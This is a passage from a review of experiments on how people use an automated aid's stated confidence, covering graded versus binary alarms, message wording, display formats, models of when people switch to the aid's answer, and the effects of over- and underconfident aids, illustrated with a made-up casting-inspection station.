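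In the binary version, grey rings marked every patch above a threshold, covering 90% of targets and 10% of other patches. In the graded version, every patch had a ring, and a stronger turquoise meant the patch was more likely to be a target. People's ratings better distinguished displays with a target from those without one in the graded version (p = 0.017), and people took no longer to answer.

The second experiment tested whether a different threshold would make binary marks as good as graded rings. The rings worked better than binary marks with a lenient threshold, which marked 95% of targets and 20% of other patches. Their advantage over binary marks with a strict threshold, which marked 80% of targets and 5% of other patches, was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The results were similar whether half or a tenth of the displays contained a target.

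The third experiment came closest to the station's choice. One version graded only the patches that a binary aid would have marked. It performed better than binary marks (p = 0.036) and about as well as grading every patch. The researchers considered the benefit of grading modest and doubted it would be enough to make such aids clearly valuable in clinics.

### Experiments in which people barely used the grades

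Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, found no such benefit. In three experiments with about 36 people each, participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. Unaided, they had a d′ of about 2. An aid with a d′ of 3, which was right 93% of the time, displayed its answer for one second before the image appeared.

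In two of the experiments the verdict came with a number, as in "Orange 2.14". Participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the remaining experiment they saw only the colour.

The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments that showed the number, and by 0.55 in the one that didn't. The average gain across all three was 0.54, which left participants' d′ 1.00 below the ideal. It was also 0.29 below what they would have achieved by relying entirely on the better of their own judgment and the aid's, which for a typical participant meant copying the aid.

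Participants leaned towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants ignored the aid's confidence number to save effort. A simple rule, such as following the aid when the number was high and otherwise relying on their own judgment, would have used some of that information.

The number itself was also hard to interpret, because the instructions didn't give enough information to work out the probability it stood for. If blue and orange images were equally common, "2.14" meant that the aid was about 99.8% likely to be right, and "0.30" meant 71%.

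Clearer formats did not solve the problem. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, repeated the task, giving people either the same raw number, a likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is under one answer than the other), or a confidence rating. In another experiment, they expressed confidence in words, with or without a visual scale. Performance was about the same with every format and always well below the ideal.

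Results were even worse in a task closer to real inspection. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) describes three experiments in which people searched X-ray images of bags for a knife, helped by a 93%-reliable aid that gave its verdict as yes/no text. Their performance was closest to that of someone who settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin.

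At the invented station, an inspector who did this would have a hit rate of 85%, halfway between their own and the system's, and a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. The resulting d′ of 2.48 is better than the inspector's own 2.12 but worse than the system's 2.93.

People also use good aids less efficiently than poor ones. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's decisions and the 60% aid did not, yet people came closest to ideal use with the 60% aid. Bartlett (2018) explains in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* that it is best to ignore a nearly useless aid, so people who neglect every aid look efficient when the aid is bad.

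Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues confirmed this with 127 people, each of whom had an easier or harder task and a more or less reliable aid. Performance fell further below the best possible level when the aid was more reliable, and also when the task was harder. People did not increase their reliance enough when they had more to gain from it, and *Leaving money on the table* reports a substantial loss of accuracy as a result. A factory that buys a better system may therefore gain much less than it would expect from the system's own figures.

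### Why the experiments disagree

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The search experiments compared graded marks with binary ones and did not measure how far people fell short of ideal performance, so people could have used the turquoise rings inefficiently and still done better than with grey ones.

The main disagreement is over whether grading adds anything. The dot-image experiments are less decisive on this than their similar averages suggest. Bartlett and McCarley gave graded and binary advice to separate groups. The plausible range for the difference between their first two experiments ran from an advantage of 0.27 in d′ for graded advice to an advantage of 0.41 for binary advice. By their models, perfect use of the grades would have added only about 0.31, so the data rule out a full benefit but not a moderate one. In the search experiments, each person tried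 both kinds of mark, which makes small differences easier to detect.

Where the confidence appears may also matter. In the search task, graded rings next to the evidence showed people which of six patches deserved attention. In the dot-image task there was nothing to search for, and people had to remember a number that disappeared before the image came up.

An experiment in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) fits this explanation. In it, 115 students searched images of five simulated cells for an abnormal one, aided by a single text verdict on the whole image. A binary aid labeled every image "normal" or "abnormal", while three graded aids withheld their verdict on uncertain images. The most selective graded aid gave a verdict on 47% of images, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. Students did slightly better with the graded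 aids than with the binary one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15).

Swanson suggested that marking the suspicious object might change the result. In earlier work that Swanson cited, people relied more on a mark than on a text message from an equally reliable aid, and performed better with the mark. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, tested a graded version of such marks, called soft highlighting, which varies the emphasis across the image. They note that experts typically reject the usual boxes around suspicious regions. People searched better with soft highlighting than with hard-edged marks.

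But location cannot be the whole explanation, because in the sonar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, graded rings at the right places on the display did not help people tell targets from noise. None of these experiments varied grading and location separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The difference in memory load is another possible cause, which an engineer can remove by keeping the confidence on screen while the inspector looks at the image.

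### Alarms with three or four levels

A likelihood alarm replaces the usual binary (on/off) signal with several levels, such as "warning" and "danger". In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found that people made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels, more with three, and the most with a binary alarm.

In contrast, Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that three alert levels helped student pilots no more than two levels did. The pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while watching for conflicts with other aircraft.

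A stricter binary alarm may work as well as one with more levels. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey gave people a second task while they responded to alarms. Both a four-level alarm and a strict binary alarm improved the joint sensitivity of person and machine compared with a lenient binary alarm. People missed the fewest events with the strict alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more of them.

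The station could copy the strict alarm by showing only the system's 115 high-confidence flags. The inspector would then have to find 30 of the 100 defective castings without help, compared with 10 before. The alarm experiment gives some reason to test this arrangement, but an inspector searching X-rays for faint pores may not find the 20 additional unflagged castings.

The most direct test on inspection images produced evidence against graded alarms. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 graduate students look for items such as knives and guns in X-rays of subway passengers' bags, 30% of which contained one. The AI aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each level. Every student judged 100 images with a binary alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with a four-level alarm that added "Warning" and "Possible safe". The message appeared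 below the image, and a red rectangle marked any item the aid had detected. A third mode hid the images that the aid had cleared.

At 70% and 80% reliability, the binary and four-level alarms did not differ significantly. At 90%, the aid alone had a d′ of 2.56. Students with the binary alarm did about 11% better than the aid, while students with the four-level alarm scored only 1.87. A student who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have matched the aid.

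The students probably overrode some of the confident "Danger" and "Safe" messages too, since uncertainty about the two middle messages does not easily explain such a large drop. At 90% reliability, only 16 images in 100 were due to receive a middle message. A student who guessed on those 16 and followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message would have had a d′ of about 2.4.

With six students per group, though, one or two people could have produced much of the effect. Each student saw only 30 forbidden items with each alarm, so one more miss lowered that student's hit rate by more than three percentage points. Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the aid, although performing worse than the aid was one of the outcomes being studied. The result is a good reason to test a graded display before adopting it, but it is too weak to show that graded alarms harm inspection when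 the system is good.

### "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely"

Wording can matter even when it carries no information about the particular image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 students to search mammograms for a simulated cancer, which was present in 30 of 300 images. A simulated aid put a message beside 20 of the 30 images with a cancer and 90 of the 270 without one. The experiment had four versions, each with a separate group:

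| Message on flagged images | Message on other images |
|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None |
| "Cancer Likely" | None |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Students had a higher d′ with "Cancer Present" than with "Cancer Likely" (p = 0.03). The wording made no significant difference to false alarms. Students missed the fewest cancers overall when the aid put "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the others. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that version in clinics.

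The stronger wording also made students follow the aid more. The difference in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was greater with "Cancer Present" than with "Cancer Likely". This difference also grew when every image had a message, and students then missed more cancers in total. An explicit "Cancer Absent" may have encouraged them to stop searching too soon.

Both wordings greatly overstated the chance of cancer, since only 20 of the 110 flagged images (18%) contained one. Students knew that the aid could be wrong but not how often, and they received no feedback during the main trials. Each group saw the same phrase on every flagged image, so the experiment did not test using "present" for strong evidence and "likely" for weaker evidence.

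The apparent benefit of the stronger wording is also uncertain. In the group that saw "Cancer Likely" on flagged images only, students missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this, and it did not happen in the other "Cancer Likely" group. If the result was due to chance, it would have made the weaker wording look worse than it is.

### Percentages, colours and bar graphs

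People may like a confidence display that does nothing for their decisions. Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, asked 74 people to accept or replace the labels that AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, gave to 160 photographs of everyday things. Half the labels were wrong, and half the photographs were cropped and blurred. Everyone used four displays:

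| Display | Labels accepted | Average time per image | Share who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | 46.2% | 16.4 s | 7% |
| Red, yellow or green label | 45.3% | 17.1 s | 17% |
| Percentage | 46.2% | 18.2 s | 26% |
| Bar graph of the five likeliest labels | 47.3% | 19.2 s | 50% |

Half the participants preferred the bar graph, and only 7% preferred to see no confidence. But none of the displays significantly raised trust. The small differences in how often people accepted labels did not depend on whether the label was right, so the displays did not make people noticeably better at accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones.

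The clarity of the photograph mattered far more. People accepted 87% of correct labels and 7% of wrong ones when the photograph was clear, compared with 60% and 31% when it was not. Ingram and colleagues found that showing confidence had no extra benefit on unclear photographs, where it should have been most useful. Inspectors' enthusiasm for a display is therefore poor evidence that it helps them.

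### Numbers, words, colours and bands at the station

These experiments give no reason to expect a large improvement from any particular format. The choice of format matters more for whether inspectors understand the confidence correctly and whether engineers can check it.

Confidence is easiest to check when it is shown as a number. An engineer can compare "About 6 in 10 flags like this are real defects" with outcomes, and the inspector can see from the wording which outcome the number refers to. "60.9%" would suggest more precision than the station can get from only 115 high-confidence flags.

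A number also takes time to read. In the experiment by Ingram and colleagues, people spent almost two seconds longer per image when they saw a percentage. The same delay would add about 17 minutes for the station's 585 flagged castings, but nearly five hours for all 10,000.

Words are quicker to take in, but the same word can stand for different probabilities. In the plan for Zhou's four-level alarm, "Danger" was right 69% of the time with the least reliable aid and 89% with the most reliable one. At the station, "possible defect" would stay on the screen even if a bad batch of metal raised the chance of a defect from 4% to 19%. Engineers who use words should assign each one a range of probabilities and change the label when the probability leaves that range.

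Colour works well beside a suspected flaw, where the inspector is already looking, but the usual traffic-light scheme is a poor choice. Ingram and colleagues used red for low confidence, but red often marks a threat on an inspection screen, so an inspector could easily take a red label on a doubtful flag to mean a definite defect. Shades of a single colour, as used in the turquoise rings, avoid that confusion. Everyone in those search experiments had passed a colour-vision test, so a station should add a word or number for inspectors who cannot tell the shades apart.

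The number of confidence bands should depend on how many different actions inspectors can take and how much evidence the engineers have. The station's two bands lead to different actions if every high-confidence casting gets a second scan and low-confidence castings get one only when they look defective. A third band would help only if inspectors responded to it differently from the other two, and it would leave fewer confirmed cases for checking each band.

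Castings that the system clears probably need no label. Grading the unmarked patches added little in the search experiments, and students missed more cancers when every mammogram had a message. A reasonable design to test at the station would therefore mark the suspected flaw in a darker or lighter shade of one colour and show "about 6 in 10" or "about 1 in 25" beside the mark while the image is on the screen.

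## Predicting when inspectors will follow the system and when they will override it

A label such as "about 6 in 10" helps an inspector judge a flag, but the inspector also has an opinion of the casting. An inspector who sees a clear pore will reject the casting whatever the label, while one who can't tell a pore from a shadow may accept even a doubtful flag. In most experiments, people tend to switch to the system's answer when its stated confidence is higher than their own, and otherwise keep their original answer.

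### The inspector's confidence and the system's

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly people's confidence in their own answers affects whether they switch to the AI's. The researchers gave 27 people visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. Each person chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching by about 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at a confidence of 2 would have a 37% chance at 3 and a 25% chance at 4.

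Trainee radiologists showed a similar pattern with real mammograms. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten residents grade 223 breasts for suspicion of cancer, then reconsider their grades four weeks later with an AI's output on the screen. The residents changed about a quarter of the grades they had little confidence in, but only 3.6% of those they were most confident in. However, nobody reread the images without the AI, and people probably revise uncertain judgements more often anyway.

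People's general opinion of the system also affects whether they follow it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants handed fewer decisions to an AI when they felt confident and more when they believed it was accurate, and their belief about the AI had the larger effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy that people had observed affected their acceptance of advice more than stated confidence did. An inspector who has watched the system fail may therefore discount a confident flag.

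*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that stated confidence was not a strong predictor of switching. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### A model of switching

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, build on a model from their group at the University of California, Irvine. It divides a decision into four steps:

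1. The person forms their own answer. Its chance of being right depends on the person's ability and the difficulty of the image.
2. The person feels low, medium or high confidence in that answer. Confidence tends to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right, but the match is imperfect.
3. The person sees the system's answer and, if the two agree, keeps their own.
4. If the two disagree, the person switches with a probability that depends on their own confidence, the system's stated confidence and which system it is.

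The group estimated the switching probabilities from people's decisions about noisy photographs. The probabilities rose with the system's confidence and fell with the person's. People saw the correct answer after every image, and they accepted more advice from the more accurate systems. They behaved much as if they were comparing the two confidence levels, though the model does not require them to do so deliberately.

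For a choice between two answers, such as "defective" and "sound", these steps lead to a simple formula. Let h be the person's chance of being right about a certain kind of item, s the system's chance, and α the probability that the person switches after a disagreement. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that the final answer is right is

s × [h + (1 − h)α] + (1 − s) × h(1 − α) = h + α(s − h)

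The first part covers cases where the system is right and the person either was already right or switches to its answer. The second part covers cases where the system is wrong and the person is right and doesn't switch.

Switching therefore helps when s is greater than h and hurts when s is smaller. The system's stated confidence estimates s and the inspector's own confidence estimates h, so comparing them makes sense. But the comparison misleads if either estimate is wrong, and it helps little if s and h are nearly equal.

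The invented station shows what an inspector could gain by switching selectively. As before, the inspector alone would reject 80% of defective castings and 10% of sound ones. Suppose, again with made-up rates, that when a flagged casting looks sound, the inspector follows 60% of high-confidence flags and 10% of low-confidence ones.

| Flag on a casting that looks sound | Castings | Defective | Flags followed | Defects caught | Sound castings rejected |
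|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence | 55 | 14 | 60% | 8 | 24 |
| Low-confidence | 409 | 4 | 10% | Fewer than 1 | 41 |
| Both, with labels | 464 | 18 | 16% | 9 | 65 |
| Both, with plain flags | 464 | 18 | 16% | 3 | 71 |

The inspector follows the same share of flags in the last two rows. With labels, though, more of the flags the inspector follows are correct, so the inspector catches three times as many of these defects and rejects slightly fewer sound castings.

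Choosing the likelier answer is not always the best policy. Of the 55 castings that look sound despite a high-confidence flag, 14 are defective. An inspector who always chose the likelier answer would pass all 55, because most are sound, and would miss the 14 defective ones.

### More switching without more accuracy

An early experiment found that people switched to an AI's prediction more selectively when they saw its confidence, but their decisions did not improve. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, gave 72 online workers eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made 40 predictions, answering alone before choosing between their own prediction and the AI's. Half saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times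 in ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these numbers were well calibrated.

Workers who were not shown the AI's confidence switched to its prediction about equally often whether that confidence was high or low. Those who were shown it switched much more often when it was above 80%, even when they had to decide whether to accept the prediction without seeing it. But showing confidence did not significantly change the accuracy of the final predictions.

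The workers' limited skill helps to explain this. They were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and they were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. In the formula, s was greater than h throughout, so there was no range of scores in which workers should generally have trusted themselves instead. The cases where the AI was unsure were hard for people too, and when it was very sure, people usually agreed with it already, which left few errors to correct.

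The possible gain was also small. By the formula, raising the probability of switching by ten percentage points across all disagreements would add about 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.65), or one percentage point, to accuracy. An experiment with 72 people could easily fail to detect a gain that small.

A newer experiment by Cohen and colleagues gave participants more room to improve. Five groups of 20 people each tried ten difficult visual puzzles, six of which the AI got right. People without AI help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the AI's probability for every possible answer did best, but not significantly better than the group that saw only the AI's chosen answer.

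People did not make full use of those probabilities and overrode too many of the AI's confident answers. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had counted automatically whenever its probability was far enough ahead of the runner-up's, and the person's answer had counted otherwise. This rule may do less well on new answers, because the researchers applied it afterwards to existing ones.

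Showing confidence did raise accuracy in an experiment where people knew little about the subject. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. Before seeing the AI's suggestions, participants were right 36% of the time. Afterwards, those who saw only the suggestions were right 52% of the time, and those who also saw a probability for each one were right 57% of the time. Neither group beat the 59% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's first suggestion.

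### Fewer wrong calls accepted, more right calls rejected

Stated confidence can also make people more cautious about all of the system's calls. In the first experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 94 people made income predictions like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The AI was about 60% confident in ten cases and right in six of them. In the other ten it was about 90% confident and right in nine. Participants gave their own answer and confidence, saw the AI's answer with or without its confidence, and then made a final decision.

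Participants who saw the AI's confidence accepted fewer of its wrong answers than participants who saw only its answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Ma and colleagues suggest that the confidence scores made people aware of the AI's uncertainty, so they relied on the AI less in general.

As at the Siemens factory, the AI gave more right answers than wrong ones (15 and five here), so a small increase in under-reliance could cancel a large fall in over-reliance. A seven-point rise in under-reliance would add about one error per person, which is as many as a 20-point fall in over-reliance would prevent.

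The same trade-off may have occurred when Cohen and colleagues gave people logic questions from a law-school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's answer followed it on 62.5% of the questions it got right, and found the correct answer on 27.5% of those it got wrong. For participants who saw its probabilities, the figures were 55.0% and 35.0%. Overall accuracy was similar, at 48.5% for the answer-only group and 47.0% for the group shown probabilities. With 20 people per group, these differences could be due to chance.

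*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw the AI's confidence became more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely to follow it when it was wrong, whereas some other recent results show a trade-off between the two.

In one study, clinicians agreed with the AI less and took longer to diagnose when its confidence was low. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 professionals in breast-cancer care, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images at each stage, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and in later stages also with its probabilities and the location of the suspected tumour.

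When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians' agreement was 0.19 points lower on a five-point scale than when they saw a diagnosis without probabilities. They also trusted the AI less and took longer. Probabilities of 90% or more did not significantly change agreement, trust or time. Showing low probabilities might therefore reduce reliance more than showing high ones increases it.

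But the AI was probably less confident about harder images, and harder images would also have slowed the clinicians and led to more disagreement. No group saw the same images with the confidence hidden, and everyone went through the stages in the same order. The effects may therefore have come partly from the difficulty of the images or from practice.

Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence slightly reduced diagnostic performance through over-reliance, but their numbers look inconsistent. They report a drop of 0.015 for high confidence as significant (p = 0.020) and a much larger drop of 0.087 for low confidence as not significant (p = 0.675). At least one of these figures may be wrong, so the study is weak evidence that high AI confidence makes clinicians less accurate.

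### Good and bad classifiers

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues tested whether the effect of showing confidence depends on how good the system is. They had 135 people sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". For each of 192 photographs, participants answered alone, received advice from one of three classifiers, gave a final answer and then saw the correct one. About half the participants also saw the classifier's confidence as shades of green.

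| Classifier | Its accuracy compared with people's | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct answer | Effect on the odds of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Well below | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| B | Similar | No significant change | 41% higher |
| C | Above | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These changes in odds are modest in percentage points. If people were right 60% of the time without the display, 14% higher odds would raise that to about 63%, and 23% lower odds would reduce it to about 54%.

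When people using the best classifier saw its confidence scores, they switched to its answer less often and did better, so the scores probably helped them avoid some bad switches. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that without the scores, people followed the classifier because they had a general impression that it was good, even when they had strong reasons to trust themselves. With the scores, they could keep their own answer when they were sure and the classifier was not.

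People changed their answers more often and did worse with the worst classifier. Poor calibration may have been as much the cause as poor accuracy. The researchers had not trained this classifier on noisy images, and its calibration error was the highest of the three. High confidence on images it could not recognise would have led people to give up right answers. Because accuracy and calibration varied together, separating their effects requires experiments that deliberately misstate the classifier's confidence.

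The results are also less certain than the published ranges suggest. Only 20 to 24 people used each combination of classifier and display. The analysis adjusted for image noise, but the paper mentions no adjustment for differences in people's skill. A few unusually good or bad participants could therefore have influenced the comparison.

Other evidence also suggests that people are influenced by the confidence of a weak system. In *The Effect of Communicating AI Confidence on Human Decision Making* (2024), 30 people at Saga University in Japan judged whether faces were real photographs or AI-generated images, with help from AIs that were right 75% or 55% of the time and had an average confidence of about 80% or 50%. Higher confidence significantly increased agreement with the weaker AI but not with the better one. The researchers suggest that people recognised the better AI from its answers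 alone and used confidence as a clue when they couldn't judge the answers. Confidence had no significant effect on participants' accuracy.

### Inspectors who misjudge themselves

People can use an AI's confidence well when they know their own limits. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) gave 132 people advice from AI classifiers whose confidence was always visible. Participants improved with all three classifiers, including one that was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy came close to the maximum possible from choosing between their own answer and the classifier's, which is the share of images that at least one of them got right.

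The researchers give three likely reasons: people are good at recognising everyday objects, they had to rate their own confidence, and they learned the correct answer after every image. A casting inspector, who looks for faint pores and rarely gets feedback, may have none of these advantages.

An inspector with too much self-confidence can dismiss the system's correct calls, and one with too little can accept its wrong calls. Ma and colleagues calculated an expected calibration error for each participant's own confidence, as engineers do for a network. Larger calibration errors correlated with more under-reliance (0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). These correlations do not show that poor calibration caused the errors, because less skilled people could easily be both worse calibrated and more often wrong.

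The later experiments provide better evidence of causation. In the second, people's confidence matched their accuracy better when they had to consider why their answer might be wrong, or when they received feedback on their confidence and accuracy. People found considering why they might be wrong more demanding and liked it less. In the third, calibrating people's self-confidence reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved their accuracy with it, but did not reduce over-reliance.

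At the invented station, the most harmful mistake would be feeling sure that a casting is sound when its pore is too faint to see. The casting would look clean, so the inspector would have no reason to doubt it. If this certainty led the inspector to follow only 20%, instead of 60%, of the high-confidence flags on castings that looked sound, the inspector would catch three of the 14 defects among them instead of eight. The inspector would first have to learn that a clean appearance is weak evidence against a confident flag, so more accurate confidence labels would not solve this problem.

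Doctors sometimes hold firmly to their own judgement, resisting good advice from an AI about as much as bad advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose initial answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct advice in only 10% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 86% of cases.

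The system's stated confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgements. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. This may be because the high-certainty cases were easier.

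An inspector's confidence after seeing the system's confidence is a poor measure of their independent judgement. Recording the inspector's answer and confidence before showing the system's answer gives a better basis for predicting whether they will switch.

### What people see when confidence is hidden

People guess how sure a system is even when its confidence score is hidden. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* found that people estimate an adviser's confidence when none is shown, and that their willingness to take advice fits those estimates. The wording, colour and layout of a supposedly neutral display can influence the guess.

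In the comparison by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, participants in the hidden-confidence groups saw one suggested answer in a fixed dark green, nearly the same shade that meant "extremely confident" on the other groups' colour scale. Even without a scale, they may have read the dark colour as a strong recommendation. If so, showing the best classifier's real confidence would have reduced switching partly by replacing an exaggerated signal.

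The colour cannot explain why showing confidence increased switching with the other two classifiers, but the number of suggestions might. Participants who saw confidence also saw the classifier's second and third choices in paler shades, which gave them more answers to switch to. The other participants saw only one bold suggestion. The results may therefore not apply to a display that only adds a percentage to a single suggestion.

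In the experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, the group that did not see the AI's confidence still saw its suggestions ranked from most to least likely, which gave them some of the same information. The gain from 52% to 57% therefore measures the effect of adding probabilities to a ranked list. The effect of adding them to a single suggestion might have been larger or smaller.

The station's engineers would face the same difficulty if they compared graded flags with plain ones. A plain flag in the darkest shade would look like a high-confidence flag, although only 15% of plain flags mark real defects. Inspectors might then accept too many plain flags, which would make the graded display look better than it is. Showing plain flags as thin grey outlines with the words "about 1 in 7 flags is a real defect" would make the comparison fairer.

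## Recognising what wrongly stated confidence does, and whether inspectors learn to correct for it

An inspector who sensibly compares their own confidence with the system's can still choose badly if the system's stated confidence is wrong. They are more likely to follow the system if that figure is too high, and more likely to override it if the figure is too low.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

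Suppose an inspector judges 70% of castings of a certain kind correctly and knows it. An overconfident system states 80% confidence for these castings but judges only 60% of them correctly. If the inspector adopts the system's answer whenever the two disagree, the inspector's accuracy falls to 60%. An underconfident system states 60% confidence but judges 80% of the castings correctly. The inspector keeps their own answers and stays at 70%, when following the system would have raised their accuracy to 80%.

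Inspectors therefore tend to rely too much on a system that overstates its confidence and too little on one that understates it. For an inspector who goes with whichever confidence is higher, the system's or their own, a misstatement does harm only if it changes which is higher. If the system stated 95% instead of a correct 85%, an inspector who was less than 85% confident would follow it either way.

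Too much confidence when the system clears a casting and too little when it flags one both lead inspectors to release defective castings. Lowering all the system's confidence numbers would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

### Confident wrong answers and unsure right ones

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles with what appeared to be an AI's help. For each puzzle, people chose one of five answers and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's suggestion, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that ten were right and ten were wrong. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so suggestions that were right half the time could still help.

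The researchers called a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated suggestions, seven had miscalibrated ones, and the other five had suggestions with medium confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated suggestions and by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated ones.

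Fregosi and colleagues also compared how often people made each reliance error with how often they avoided it. A value of 1 in this table means the two were equally common, and a higher value means the error was more common.

| Error | "Calibrated" suggestions | "Miscalibrated" suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Keeping a wrong answer when the AI's was right | 0.54 | 6.29 |

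High confidence in a wrong suggestion made people more likely to accept it, but they still usually rejected it. Low confidence in a right suggestion did more damage, because people who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it.

These figures in effect compare levels of confidence. Only a wrong suggestion can lead to over-reliance, and the researchers define a wrong suggestion as "calibrated" when its confidence is low. The paper therefore reports the same over-reliance value for calibrated and low-confidence suggestions (0.14), and for miscalibrated and high-confidence ones (0.46). The experiment shows that people follow advice more readily when it is stated confidently, even if the confidence is misplaced.

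### Why a single answer cannot be miscalibrated

Calibration is measured across many calls, so even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in five of the calls it makes with 80% confidence. The scheme used in the puzzle experiment would label each of those errors miscalibrated. At the invented station, where the confidence figures are accurate by design, it would mislabel 45 wrong high-confidence flags and 20 correct low-confidence ones in this way.

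The scheme mixes calibration with discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right suggestions from wrong ones. Unless discrimination is perfect, a system will give some wrong suggestions with high confidence and some right ones with low confidence. People who use its confidence will tend to do better on items where a right suggestion has high confidence or a wrong one has low confidence. A gap like the one between 20 points and 2 points could therefore appear even with a perfectly calibrated system. In the experiment, confidence matched correctness in this way on only eight of 15 puzzles, so the labels were almost useless as a guide to which suggestions were right.

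The puzzles may also have contributed to the gap. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each category used different puzzles, so the "calibrated" ones may have been easier to correct with help. With 184 people, the researchers could estimate the 20-point gain precisely for those eight puzzles, but other puzzles might have given a different result. Fregosi and colleagues recommend that future studies randomise the order and use "probabilistic calibration".

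*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a simulated assistant built that way. For each question, a program picks a confidence between 50% and 95% and makes the assistant right with that probability. An overconfident version states confidence in the same range but is right less often. By its formula, answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right about 77% of the time. Its overall accuracy is about 65%, compared with 72.5% for the first version, so comparing the two would mix the effects of calibration and accuracy.

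### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

Two online experiments with a total of 252 people avoided that problem by changing only the AI's stated confidence. People decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and were right about 65% of the time without help. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, while its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

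In the first experiment, people practised on ten photographs without learning the correct answers, then judged 30 more. They found it hard to notice when the AI's stated confidence was wrong and tended to assume it was accurate. The overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong answers, and the underconfident one led them to reject more right answers. Both improved people's accuracy less than the calibrated AI did. An average error of ten percentage points in the stated confidence was enough to cause these effects.

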